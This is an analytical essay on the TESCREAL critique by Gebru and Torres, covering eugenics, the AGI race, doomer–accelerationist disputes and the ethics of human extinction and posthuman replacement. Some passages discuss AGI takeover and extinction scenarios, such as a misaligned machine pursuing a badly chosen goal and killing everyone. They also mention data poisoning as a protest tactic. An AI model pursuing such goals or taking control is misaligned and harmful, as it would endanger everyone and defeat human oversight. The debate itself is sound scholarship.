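The TESCREAL ideologies overlap, but much more in some places than in others. Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" and describes the next three ideologies as variations on it. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that the later part of the acronym does not have to be transhumanist at all, and suggested that the common element was maximising some kind of utility. That is a much looser connection, since many economists also maximise utility. Torres admits that Extropianism is mostly defunct but keeps it in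 the acronym for its legacy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said that he has never met a cosmist.

Torres also defines "TESCREAList" in two ways in the same essay, first as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle and later as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". Yudkowsky fits both definitions. He is a transhumanist, a founder of the Rationalist community and a former singularitarian who wrote in 2000 that the singularity was good and that people should help make it happen.

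The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is harder to classify. He put the word "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, and his hopes that AI will augment human intelligence and make interstellar travel possible link him to transhumanism and cosmism. But in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, he listed "existential risk", the central concern of most longtermists, among the slogans of a campaign to demoralise society. He therefore passes the looser test but probably fails the stricter one.

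The looser test puts Andreessen in the same category as Yudkowsky, who wants governments to shut down the research he wants to speed up. It would also cover someone who donates to malaria charities and reads LessWrong but has no wish to become posthuman. Being "linked" to the ideologies is decent evidence of the circles a person moves in, but not of what they want to happen with AI.

### The eugenics argument

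Eugenics began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century as a programme for improving the human stock. Eugenicists encouraged people with favoured traits to have more children and tried to stop those they considered unfit from having any. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. Their second wave followed the development of genetic engineering, which raised the possibility of altering people within a single generation. Transhumanism belongs to this second wave as a form of what philosophers call "liberal eugenics", in which people choose enhancements for themselves or their children without state compulsion. Torres doubts that such a programme would remain voluntary.

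The evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley connects the two waves. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. It is hard to argue that he had left eugenics behind, because he took the post after promoting transhumanism. Gebru said she had expected a subtle, roundabout connection and was surprised to find a direct one.

The historical claim is sound for transhumanism, then, but an idea's origins alone do not discredit it. Galton also pioneered the statistics of correlation, and nobody holds his eugenics against people who use those statistics. Gebru and Torres therefore argue that the old attitudes survived along with the ideas, and much of their evidence concerns Bostrom.

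In 1996 Bostrom wrote to the Extropian mailing list that "Blacks are more stupid than whites", and used a racial slur later in the message. Torres found the email, and Bostrom apologised in January 2023. He repudiated the message and said it had never represented his views. Torres objects that Bostrom did not withdraw the claim about race and intelligence. Bostrom left the question of genetic differences between groups to other researchers and did not say that the claim was false.

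Torres also quotes a passage on fertility from Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk. Bostrom wrote that advanced civilisation might depend on having enough "intellectually talented individuals", and that in some places such people seemed to have fewer children. Over a long period, humanity might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". This was a standard worry of the first eugenicists, and Bostrom discussed it under the heading of "dysgenic" pressures. But Torres stops the quotation too early, before Bostrom explains why he thought the danger was unlikely to materialise. He noted that IQ scores had been rising, and that natural selection works too slowly for the problem to matter before other developments overtake it. He also thought parents would soon be able to select genes for intelligence, which supports Torres's point about liberal eugenics better than the passage Torres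 quotes.

Other evidence comes from the wider community. Several leading longtermists have approvingly cited the work of Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and IQ. A former effective altruist reported in Vox that the movement's leaders had tested a scoring system for members that deducted points for an IQ below 120, rewarded work on AI safety and penalised work on global poverty. Torres adds that Peter Singer defended infanticide for some disabled babies in a 1980s book, although Singer's reasons concerned suffering and the interests of families, not the quality of the population.

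This shows that some influential people admired intelligence in ways that early eugenicists would have recognised, but not that effective altruism descends from eugenics. Its founders began with a charity for the global poor, and many of its donors would gain nothing from a world of posthumans.

Elon Musk's pronatalism, the belief that people should have more children, raises a similar difficulty. Musk called MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy", and has said that falling birth rates threaten civilisation more than global warming does. Someone who counts future lives by the trillion has a reason to want more births, and in 2023 the writer Dave Troy traced Musk's pronatalism to the TESCREAL ideologies. But many politicians with no interest in space also worry about birth rates, because of pensions. The concern becomes eugenic when it is about which people have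 children. Musk came close to this when he told his biographer Ashlee Vance that smart people were having too few children, though he denied that only smart people should have them.

### Influence on the AGI race, and its causes

Torres states the causal claim most strongly in an encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*, writing that the AGI race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". In Torres's account, believers expect AGI to become superintelligent, after which humanity could give it the job of "paradise-engineering", a phrase Torres takes from Bostrom. They think utopia is probably unattainable without superintelligent AGI, so they have a reason to build it as fast as they can while keeping it under control.

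The founding of the three best-known AGI companies offers a good deal of evidence that these ideas mattered:

- Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded both the Cambridge centre for existential risk and the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in DeepMind.
- Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI" and said he was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.
- Former OpenAI researchers, many with EA ties, founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was not careful enough, and much of their early money came from backers connected with the movement.

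In a May 2026 Religion News Service article, *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company". Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the EA funder Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, joined the company in 2025. Altman's $180 million investment in a start-up that aims to prolong human life also fits the TESCREAL concept.

All this is evidence that the ideologies influenced the race. To show that they caused it, Torres would have to show that without them there would have been no race, or a much slower one. That is harder, because Microsoft and Google supplied much of the money and had ordinary commercial reasons for doing so. An investor who expects machines to do most paid work has a reason to fund them, whatever the investor thinks about posthumans. In the Truthdig essay, Torres grants that both companies are "of course"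 driven by profit, but calls the TESCREAL bundle the other part of the picture and "no less integral".

The sequence of events makes a more limited claim plausible, that the ideologies help to explain why certain companies set out to build AGI, while competition and profit explain much of the later spending. A small group of people took AGI seriously when most computer scientists thought it was a joke, and they founded or funded companies to pursue it. Gebru remembers that researchers in her field used to laugh at talk of AI as a devil. Large corporations invested far more money once the technology looked profitable.

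Some of the evidence also suggests that people who feared AGI sped up its development without meaning to. Tallinn, Yudkowsky and the founders of Anthropic were all worried about AGI. Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky was partly a taunt, because it credited AGI's most prominent opponent with doing more than anyone to speed it up. If Altman is right, fear of AGI helped to start the race to build it, and people could share that fear without wanting a posthuman utopia.

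### Testing a system with no defined use

Gebru and Torres also object to AGI on engineering grounds. An engineer who knows what a system is for can work out how it might fail and test it under those conditions. A bridge has a maximum load, and a medical scanner has a list of diseases to detect. AGI has no such specification. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* points out that AGI's builders do not agree on a definition. OpenAI's charter describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which covers most paid work. If a system is supposed to do any task, nobody can write down the conditions under which it must be safe.

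The paper connects this problem with existing harms. Jaiswal reports that larger systems use more energy and need datasets too big for their builders to document, and that the damage falls disproportionately on marginalised groups. Companies can present their products as almost human, which helps them avoid responsibility for what the products do. They can also call themselves "AI safety" organisations while releasing unsafe systems. Gebru and Torres advise researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

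The strength of this argument does not depend on the history involving Galton and Huxley. Its weakness is that some useful tests of general systems are still possible. Evaluators can check whether a general model helps people make weapons or gives dangerous medical advice, and regulators can approve it for some uses and forbid others. However, these checks find only the dangers that people thought to look for, so they give much weaker assurance than a test against a complete specification. Narrow systems can be dangerous too. A program that designs viruses has a clear purpose, but Torres's own early work on agential risk explains why that would not make it safe.

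### Doomers and accelerationists

Torres uses the TESCREAL bundle to explain the quarrel between "doomers", who expect AGI to kill everyone unless somebody stops it, and "accelerationists", who want it built quickly with little regulation. According to Torres, both camps hope for digital life, vastly greater intelligence and the colonisation of space, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to destroy humanity first. Torres calls this a family dispute, and told The Independent that it leaves out the questions AI ethicists ask about discrimination and environmental damage.

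Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, became popular in 2023 partly as a mockery of effective altruism. An early e/acc website included the phrase "no affinity for biological humans" and a promise to preserve "the light of technocapital". Gebru and Torres discussed adding e/acc to the acronym. Torres told Religion News Service that effective altruists mostly think society isn't ready for superintelligence and e/accs think it is, but that both want a civilisation spread over many galaxies. The movements grouped under TESCREAL can be hostile to one another. After the April 2026 attack on Altman's home, Andreessen blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" and posted a photograph of Charles Manson, while Yudkowsky partly blamed the accelerationists.

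OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 is doubtful evidence of a clash between ideologies, whether or not those ideologies belong to one family. On 17 November the directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Two of the directors who voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, so many commentators described a revolt by cautious directors against a chief executive in a hurry. The episode fits Torres's account in that both sides belonged to a company whose stated purpose was to build AGI. But Toner later said that the directors acted because Altman had withheld information from them, and an outside review found a breakdown of trust, not a dispute over product safety.

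The metaphor works best as a description of what the two camps take for granted, but it understates their disagreement. They disagree about whether delay would only set back medical and economic progress by some years or is necessary to prevent everyone's death.

### Shared premises and shared beliefs

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, a Rationalist writer, accepts that the two camps share assumptions. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats arguing would mostly notice their agreement on elections, the right to criticize leaders and equality before the law. "Liberal democracy" would be a useful name for these shared beliefs. In the same way, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will help decide the course of the future and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. An outsider who doesn't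 know this will struggle to follow the argument between them.

Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist can be persuaded that AI is dangerous while rejecting transhumanism. Similarly, Republicans and Democrats both support liberal democracy, but it doesn't follow that a Republican supports a Democrat's policies. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AGI, also warns that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, writing on the blog of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles.

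Gebru and Torres partly allow for this. They write that the ideologies drive the AGI race even though not everyone who works on AGI subscribes to them, and Torres has said that not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views. By 2026 Torres was giving a broader answer, that the bundle is a secular religion big enough to contain a "clash of eschatologies". Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, likewise compares the camps to sects or denominations. The comparison explains how bitter enemies can belong together, but it does not answer Brennan's complaint. It would be a mistake to blame Quakers for the papacy, even though Quakers and Catholics are both Christians.

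Brennan disputed even the shared expectations, telling Religion News Service in 2026 that Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did, whereas many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to make people immortal. Brennan also rejected Torres's description of Yudkowsky as pro-extinction, a description that depends on whether replacement by posthumans counts as extinction. But Brennan conceded that Rationalists often dislike Andreessen because their views are so close to his.

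Brennan's essay also criticises Torres's own positions. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, and Brennan asks how anyone could enforce it without at least the threat of force that Torres condemns in Yudkowsky. Torres had also written in favour of slowing or completely halting technological innovation, and Brennan replies that premature babies and people on ventilators depend on such technology. The point about enforcement is a good one, but neither point bears on whether the seven ideologies form a bundle, because a person can describe a movement accurately and still propose a bad alternative.

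Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on machine intelligence at the Australian National University, objects to the history. He told Religion News Service that the account is "highly polemical" and ignores strands in the history of AI that do not fit it. One candidate is the 1955 proposal that named the field, in which John McCarthy and three colleagues hoped to make machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence, more than 30 years before the Extropians organised. Gebru has said that eugenic undertones run through AI from McCarthy's generation onwards. If she is right, the ambition to build thinking machines may be connected with eugenics, but the connection would predate the TESCREAL movement and so could not depend on it.

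Lazar added that scholars had engaged little with the concept because Gebru and Torres attack people who disagree with them on social media. Torres answered that the term is relatively new and that people use it with "growing frequency". Torres also said that the polemics were "in the eye of the beholder", and that there was good reason to be upset about a movement so powerful and often racist. These answers do not address the missing history.

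### The spread of the term

Journalists took up the word before scholars could read the paper. By June 2023 the Financial Times, Business Insider and VentureBeat had all used or investigated it, and Scientific American published a favourable article that December. Left-wing magazines have been especially receptive. In Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres told an interviewer that the Extropians had put Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* on their official reading list. Jacobin (2025) used the concept to ask whether technology magnates care about human lives.

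Much of this coverage relies mainly on Torres, so it is better evidence of interest in the concept than of independent agreement with it. Academic use is growing more slowly. Researchers cite the First Monday paper in debates over whether AGI is a coherent goal, and the Oxford Research Encyclopedia commissioned Torres to write its entry on TESCREAL. Some writers have extended the term well beyond AI, including Neşe Devenot, who has applied it to wealthy investors in psychedelic medicine. Epstein discussed the ideologies in his book *Tech Agnostic*, and in 2026 the concept reached cinema audiences in the documentary *Ghost in the Machine*.

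## Human extinction and the race to build AGI

Longtermists think human extinction would be uniquely bad because it would cut off an enormous future. Torres's fullest response to this view is *Human Extinction*, a 542-page book that Routledge published in 2023. The first half is a history of the idea that humanity could die out. The second half is about what Torres calls existential ethics, the study of whether extinction would be bad or wrong, and why. Torres's later writing on AI relies heavily on this half.

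### How extinction became thinkable

Torres argues that for most of Western history almost nobody believed humanity could disappear for good. People have imagined the end of the world for thousands of years, but in a world that ends with the Last Judgement, people still exist afterwards. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) gives two reasons for this belief. The first is the Great Chain of Being, a model of nature as a series of creatures whose completeness reflected God's perfection, so no species could die out, including ours. The second is Christian belief about the end of time. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* explains that, for a Christian, people have immortal souls and a part in a cosmic plan that cannot unfold without them.

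Georges Cuvier and other naturalists overturned the first belief in the early 1800s by showing that species had died out. But a Christian could accept that the mammoth had gone and still trust God to preserve humanity, so Torres's explanation also depends on the decline of Christianity among the educated classes later in the century.

In *Human Extinction*, Torres divides the history into five "existential moods", or widely shared outlooks on whether and how humanity might end.

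| Approximate dates | Prevailing belief | What produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Antiquity to the 1850s | Humanity cannot die out | For most of the period, the Great Chain of Being and Christianity |
| 1850s to the mid-20th century | Humanity will die out, but only in the distant future | The second law of thermodynamics, which implied that the Sun would run down |
| 1945 to about 1980 | Humanity could soon destroy itself | Nuclear weapons, especially the hydrogen bomb tests of the 1950s |
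| 1980s and 1990s | Nature could also kill everyone, with little warning | Evidence that an asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs |
| About 2000 onwards | The worst is still to come | New technologies, climate change and the loss of species |

The dates mark changes in what educated people commonly believed, and some writers were well ahead of them. Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man*, about the sole survivor of a pandemic, appeared in 1826. Philosophers have little earlier work to draw on when they ask whether extinction would be bad, because few people examine the ethics of something they think impossible. Torres says that philosophers began to explore the full range of answers systematically only in about 2015.

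### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres separates Going Extinct, the process by which people die out, from Being Extinct, the state of affairs afterwards. The difference is like that between dying and being dead. The British philosopher Derek Parfit set out the standard test in 1984, comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because killing the last 1 per cent would also prevent every later generation.

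Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, uses a graph to show the disagreement over how bad human extinction would be. Nearly everyone agrees that a catastrophe gets worse as more people die, but people disagree about what happens to the line on the graph when the last person dies.

| Family of views | When the last person dies, the badness | Main reason | If everyone freely stopped having children |
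|---|---|---|---|
| Further-loss | Jumps | Extinction also destroys future happiness, knowledge, art or morality | Still very bad |
| Equivalence | Stays level | Nobody is left to be harmed | Not bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | Falls | Human suffering, or human damage to nature, has ended | Better than carrying on |

Longtermists hold further-loss views, but so do many people who reject their arithmetic. Hans Jonas thought humans were the only creatures known to be capable of moral responsibility, so morality would vanish from the universe with them. Other philosophers regret the projects humanity would leave unfinished. Günther Anders, who wrote about the atomic bomb, thought the dead would die a second time because nobody would remember them. Torres's objections to total utilitarianism don't refute any of these reasons, so someone could accept everything in the 2021 essays and still think extinction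 would be a tragedy in itself.

Torres describes themself as "with some qualifications, an equivalence theorist". They still think that an AI that killed 8 billion people would cause unimaginable harm, and that this harm is reason enough to prevent it. They add that an extinction could involve suffering that other disasters do not, because people who knew they were the last could not take comfort in the thought that life would go on.

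This extra suffering complicates the claim that voluntary extinction would not be bad. If everyone stopped having children, the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to feed or nurse them. David Benatar, a South African philosopher who wants humanity to die out, suggests that creating some new people might be justified to make extinction less painful. An equivalence theorist can count the last generation's misery as part of Going Extinct, so it doesn't refute the theory, but an extinction that harmed nobody would be very hard to arrange.

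### Anti-natalism and the "pro-extinctionist" label

Benatar is the best-known defender of anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. His main argument rests on an asymmetry between harms and benefits:

| | If a person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Good that it is absent |
| Pleasure | Good | Not bad that it is absent |

In the first row, never existing has the advantage. Benatar thinks existence has no advantage in the second row, because missing pleasure is bad only when somebody is deprived of it. He concludes that coming into existence is always a net harm, and that humanity should die out by having no more children. By this argument, even a blissful life would be a net harm if it contained a single pinprick. Benatar also needs to defend treating the two absences differently. If an absent pleasure isn't bad when nobody misses it, it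 is unclear why an absent pain should be good when nobody enjoys the relief.

Torres's equivalence view includes Benatar's claim that the absence of future pleasure is not bad, but it doesn't require his claim that the absence of future pain is good. Someone who holds the view can think it is permissible to have children and also permissible for everyone to decide not to.

Torres has some sympathy for the pessimists. Torres thinks that suffering counts for more than happiness, and identifies as an "empirical pessimist", someone who thinks the world happens to be very bad but could have been otherwise. In support, Torres cites a page of figures on human misery, including 735 million malnourished people and an estimated 50 million in modern slavery. A peer reviewer replied that the number of people who are well off has been rising too. Torres's figures cover only suffering, so they don't show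 whether it outweighs the good in people's lives. That also depends on how much extra weight suffering deserves.

The press has sometimes called Torres a "pro-extinctionist", and Torres's book *Human Extinction* gives the label some basis. According to the publisher's description, Torres argues that dying out would usually be terrible, but that the result "might be, on balance, good". The second claim comes close to Torres's later definition of a pro-extinctionist as anyone who thinks that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, even if they oppose every violent way of getting there.

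But Torres told The Observer in 2023 that in practice they did not "wish to see or promote" extinction, and in the 2025 paper they wrote, "I am not a pro-extinctionist." They added that they were somewhat sympathetic to the arguments for pro-extinctionism, and also to a further-loss view they call "humanism". The label is therefore inaccurate as a description of what Torres wants to happen. It more closely describes a value judgment that Torres considered in 2023 and has since declined to adopt. *La dictadura del futuro* (2026), a Spanish-language essay on the same debate, defends Torres's willingness to question whether extinction must be bad, arguing that it lets people set their priorities according to present suffering.

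### Replacement by digital posthumans

Suppose that engineers create digital posthumans who are conscious, happier and far more intelligent than people, and that the last biological humans die out over the following century. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, calls this terminal extinction, because *Homo sapiens* has disappeared forever. Final extinction would also require that our species leave no successors, and here the posthumans are its successors.

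Torres counts the outcome as human extinction because they use "human" for our own species. Many transhumanists and longtermists use the word more broadly. Greaves and MacAskill include any descendants "with at least comparable moral status", even non-biological ones, so by their definition humanity would have survived. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns also finds that philosophers writing about extinction use the word in many ways without clear agreement. Torres points out that two people can both say we must prevent human extinction even if one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other hopes to replace it.

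Torres adds a third category, normative extinction, for successors who lack something they ought to have. A badly designed AGI that killed everyone and then made paperclips forever would technically be our successor, but most transhumanists would regard a universe of paperclips as no better than an empty one. Torres objects that they care much more about what replaces us than about whether we are replaced.

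In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) classes the wish for such a replacement as pro-extinctionism. They use "digital eugenics" for the kind that would eliminate biology altogether, by either uploading human minds to computers or building separate AIs to take over. Some of the people Torres quotes plainly fit the pro-extinctionist label. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that we should "engineer our extinction" once artificial creatures could have better lives with the same resources. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in San Francisco in 2025 on building a "worthy successor" that people would gladly allow to govern in humanity's place.

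Others fit less well:

- Peter Thiel, the technology investor, hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, but then answered yes. He wants to transform his body and keep it.
- Sam Altman signed up in 2018 to have his brain preserved for uploading. This shows what he wants for himself, and he could want it without wishing for anyone else to disappear.
- Yudkowsky said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about one another and enjoy life. He was answering a hypothetical question, and in practice he campaigns to stop the AI research that he expects to kill everyone.

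Torres connects these statements to human extinction by predicting that posthumans would have no reason to keep ordinary people around. This fear is reasonable, but Torres grants in the Salon essay that the two groups might coexist.

Brennan rejects the description of Yudkowsky as pro-extinction. One reason to reject it is that an upload with a person's memories, character and plans may still be that person. If so, people who uploaded themselves would have changed bodies without dying. Torres replies that software can be copied. If one copy of you were running in France and another in China, you would be in two places at once, and if somebody deleted one copy, you would be both alive and dead. Torres concludes that a self cannot be uploaded.

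The argument works against the claim that both copies are you. It is less decisive when there is only one upload, although it would be odd if your survival depended on whether somebody had made a second copy elsewhere. Parfit instead concluded from such cases that continuity of memory and character, not strict identity, is what matters in survival, even if two later people have it. On his view, an upload could be as good as staying alive whether or not it was the same person.

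The dispute is partly about what it takes for a person to survive and partly about whether the survival of *Homo sapiens* matters in itself. If uploading kills people, universal uploading would be a disaster by almost any standard. If people survive uploading, the species would still disappear, but an equivalence theorist would have no objection as long as everyone had chosen freely and nobody had suffered.

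In the 2024 Truthdig essay *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres identifies as a humanist, which they define as someone who opposes any posthuman replacing or marginalising our species within the next few centuries or millennia. But their equivalence view doesn't support such general opposition. It would have to rest on the further-loss "humanism", for which they express only some sympathy. Another argument in the essay fits their ethics much better. Most philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists insist that extinction must be voluntary, whereas many of those who welcome AI successors would accept a takeover that people had not agreed to and might violently resist.

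### From accidental extinction to the "merge"

In August 2022 Torres was still warning in The Washington Post that AI could wipe out humanity by accident. Much as in their 2019 articles, they worried that a machine more capable than its makers might pursue a badly chosen goal and kill everyone in the process.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, for which Torres had once written, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted time to make advanced AI safe. Torres supports a moratorium that would go further and, as Brennan notes, might be permanent. A short pause makes more sense for someone who hopes to build AGI later than for someone who thinks nobody should build it.

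Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed it. Torres responded that such statements distract from the harm AI companies have already done, and that many notable signatories meant something different by "extinction" than the public would. Torres argued that if an AGI killed everyone next year, these signatories would mainly regret that a posthuman civilisation never came about.

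Torres may be right about what some signatories would mourn, but that makes little difference to the danger the statement describes. A hostile AGI would end *Homo sapiens* and also prevent the posthuman future, so people who value either have reason to stop it. The definitions matter more if the technology works as intended, because a safe AGI would satisfy someone who wants good successors but could be what someone on "Team Human" fears.

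The harms that Torres wants the public to hear more about include algorithmic bias, the use of writers' and artists' work without permission, the replacement of workers and the concentration of wealth in technology companies. Unlike extinction, these harms can already be observed, and regulators can act on them without a theory of superintelligence. But their existence isn't evidence that the risk of extinction is imaginary. Halting the training of bigger models would also address some of the present harms and some of the extinction risk, which may be why Torres can stress present harms and support a moratorium.

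By 2025 Torres had become openly doubtful about the danger they had described in 2022. In the paper on superintelligence, Torres assumes for the sake of argument that a machine kills everyone, but says they are "quite skeptical" of the doomers' case. They dismiss *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues of how superintelligence might arrive, as mostly science fiction, arguing that each added detail makes a story more believable but less likely to be true. That is a reason to doubt the forecast's exact sequence of events, but not the much less detailed claim that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Torres still lists AI as "perhaps" among the new threats to human survival.

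In October 2025 Torres reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. According to the summary Truthdig published with the review, the two "hide their radical transhumanist agenda" behind concern about AI safety. Torres and Yudkowsky agree that companies should stop trying to build AGI now, but they disagree about how likely it is to kill everyone and what should happen if somebody solves the safety problem. In that case, Yudkowsky would welcome a future of digital minds, while Torres would still want to prevent it. Brennan thinks the quarrel is entirely about what utopia should look like, which describes it fairly well apart from the disagreement about risk.

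However, Yudkowsky's hopes for the distant future do not affect whether his prediction is correct. A reader who does not want to become posthuman can still accept his case for a halt, and would then have good reason to work with him until a halt is in place.

In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, an essay published in The Nation in July, Torres (2026) moves from the danger of sudden death to that of gradual replacement. Altman wrote in 2017 that humanity's best chance of surviving superintelligence was to merge with it. Torres sees early signs of this merger in students who leave their thinking to chatbots, teenagers who use AI for companionship and employers who hope to replace their staff. Torres fears that people will get used to these seemingly small changes until a world run by digital beings no longer seems strange.

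Some of the evidence is thin. Torres asked a class of 350 students to raise their hands if they knew a classmate who had used AI to write an entire assignment, and two-thirds did, but many of them could have been thinking of the same few classmates. People could also use chatbots to write essays for centuries without ever wanting to give up their bodies. Torres goes furthest beyond the evidence in claiming that, by Altman's own account, most people will be enslaved and then eliminated. Altman said that conflict with the machines might happen if people failed to merge with them, and Torres added the claim that billionaires would keep everyone else out of the merger.

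The argument about dependence is more persuasive, and it does not require anyone to upload a mind. People who can no longer work or study without AI would lose much of their power to refuse it, whatever the companies' long-term aims. Torres therefore wants resistance to begin early, through boycotts, protests, "data poisoning" (spoiling the data models learn from) and pressure on politicians to regulate the industry. In the essay, Torres does not specify what the regulations should require. Boycotts could reduce a company's income and data poisoning could make its models worse, but neither resolves Brennan's question about how anyone would enforce a moratorium.
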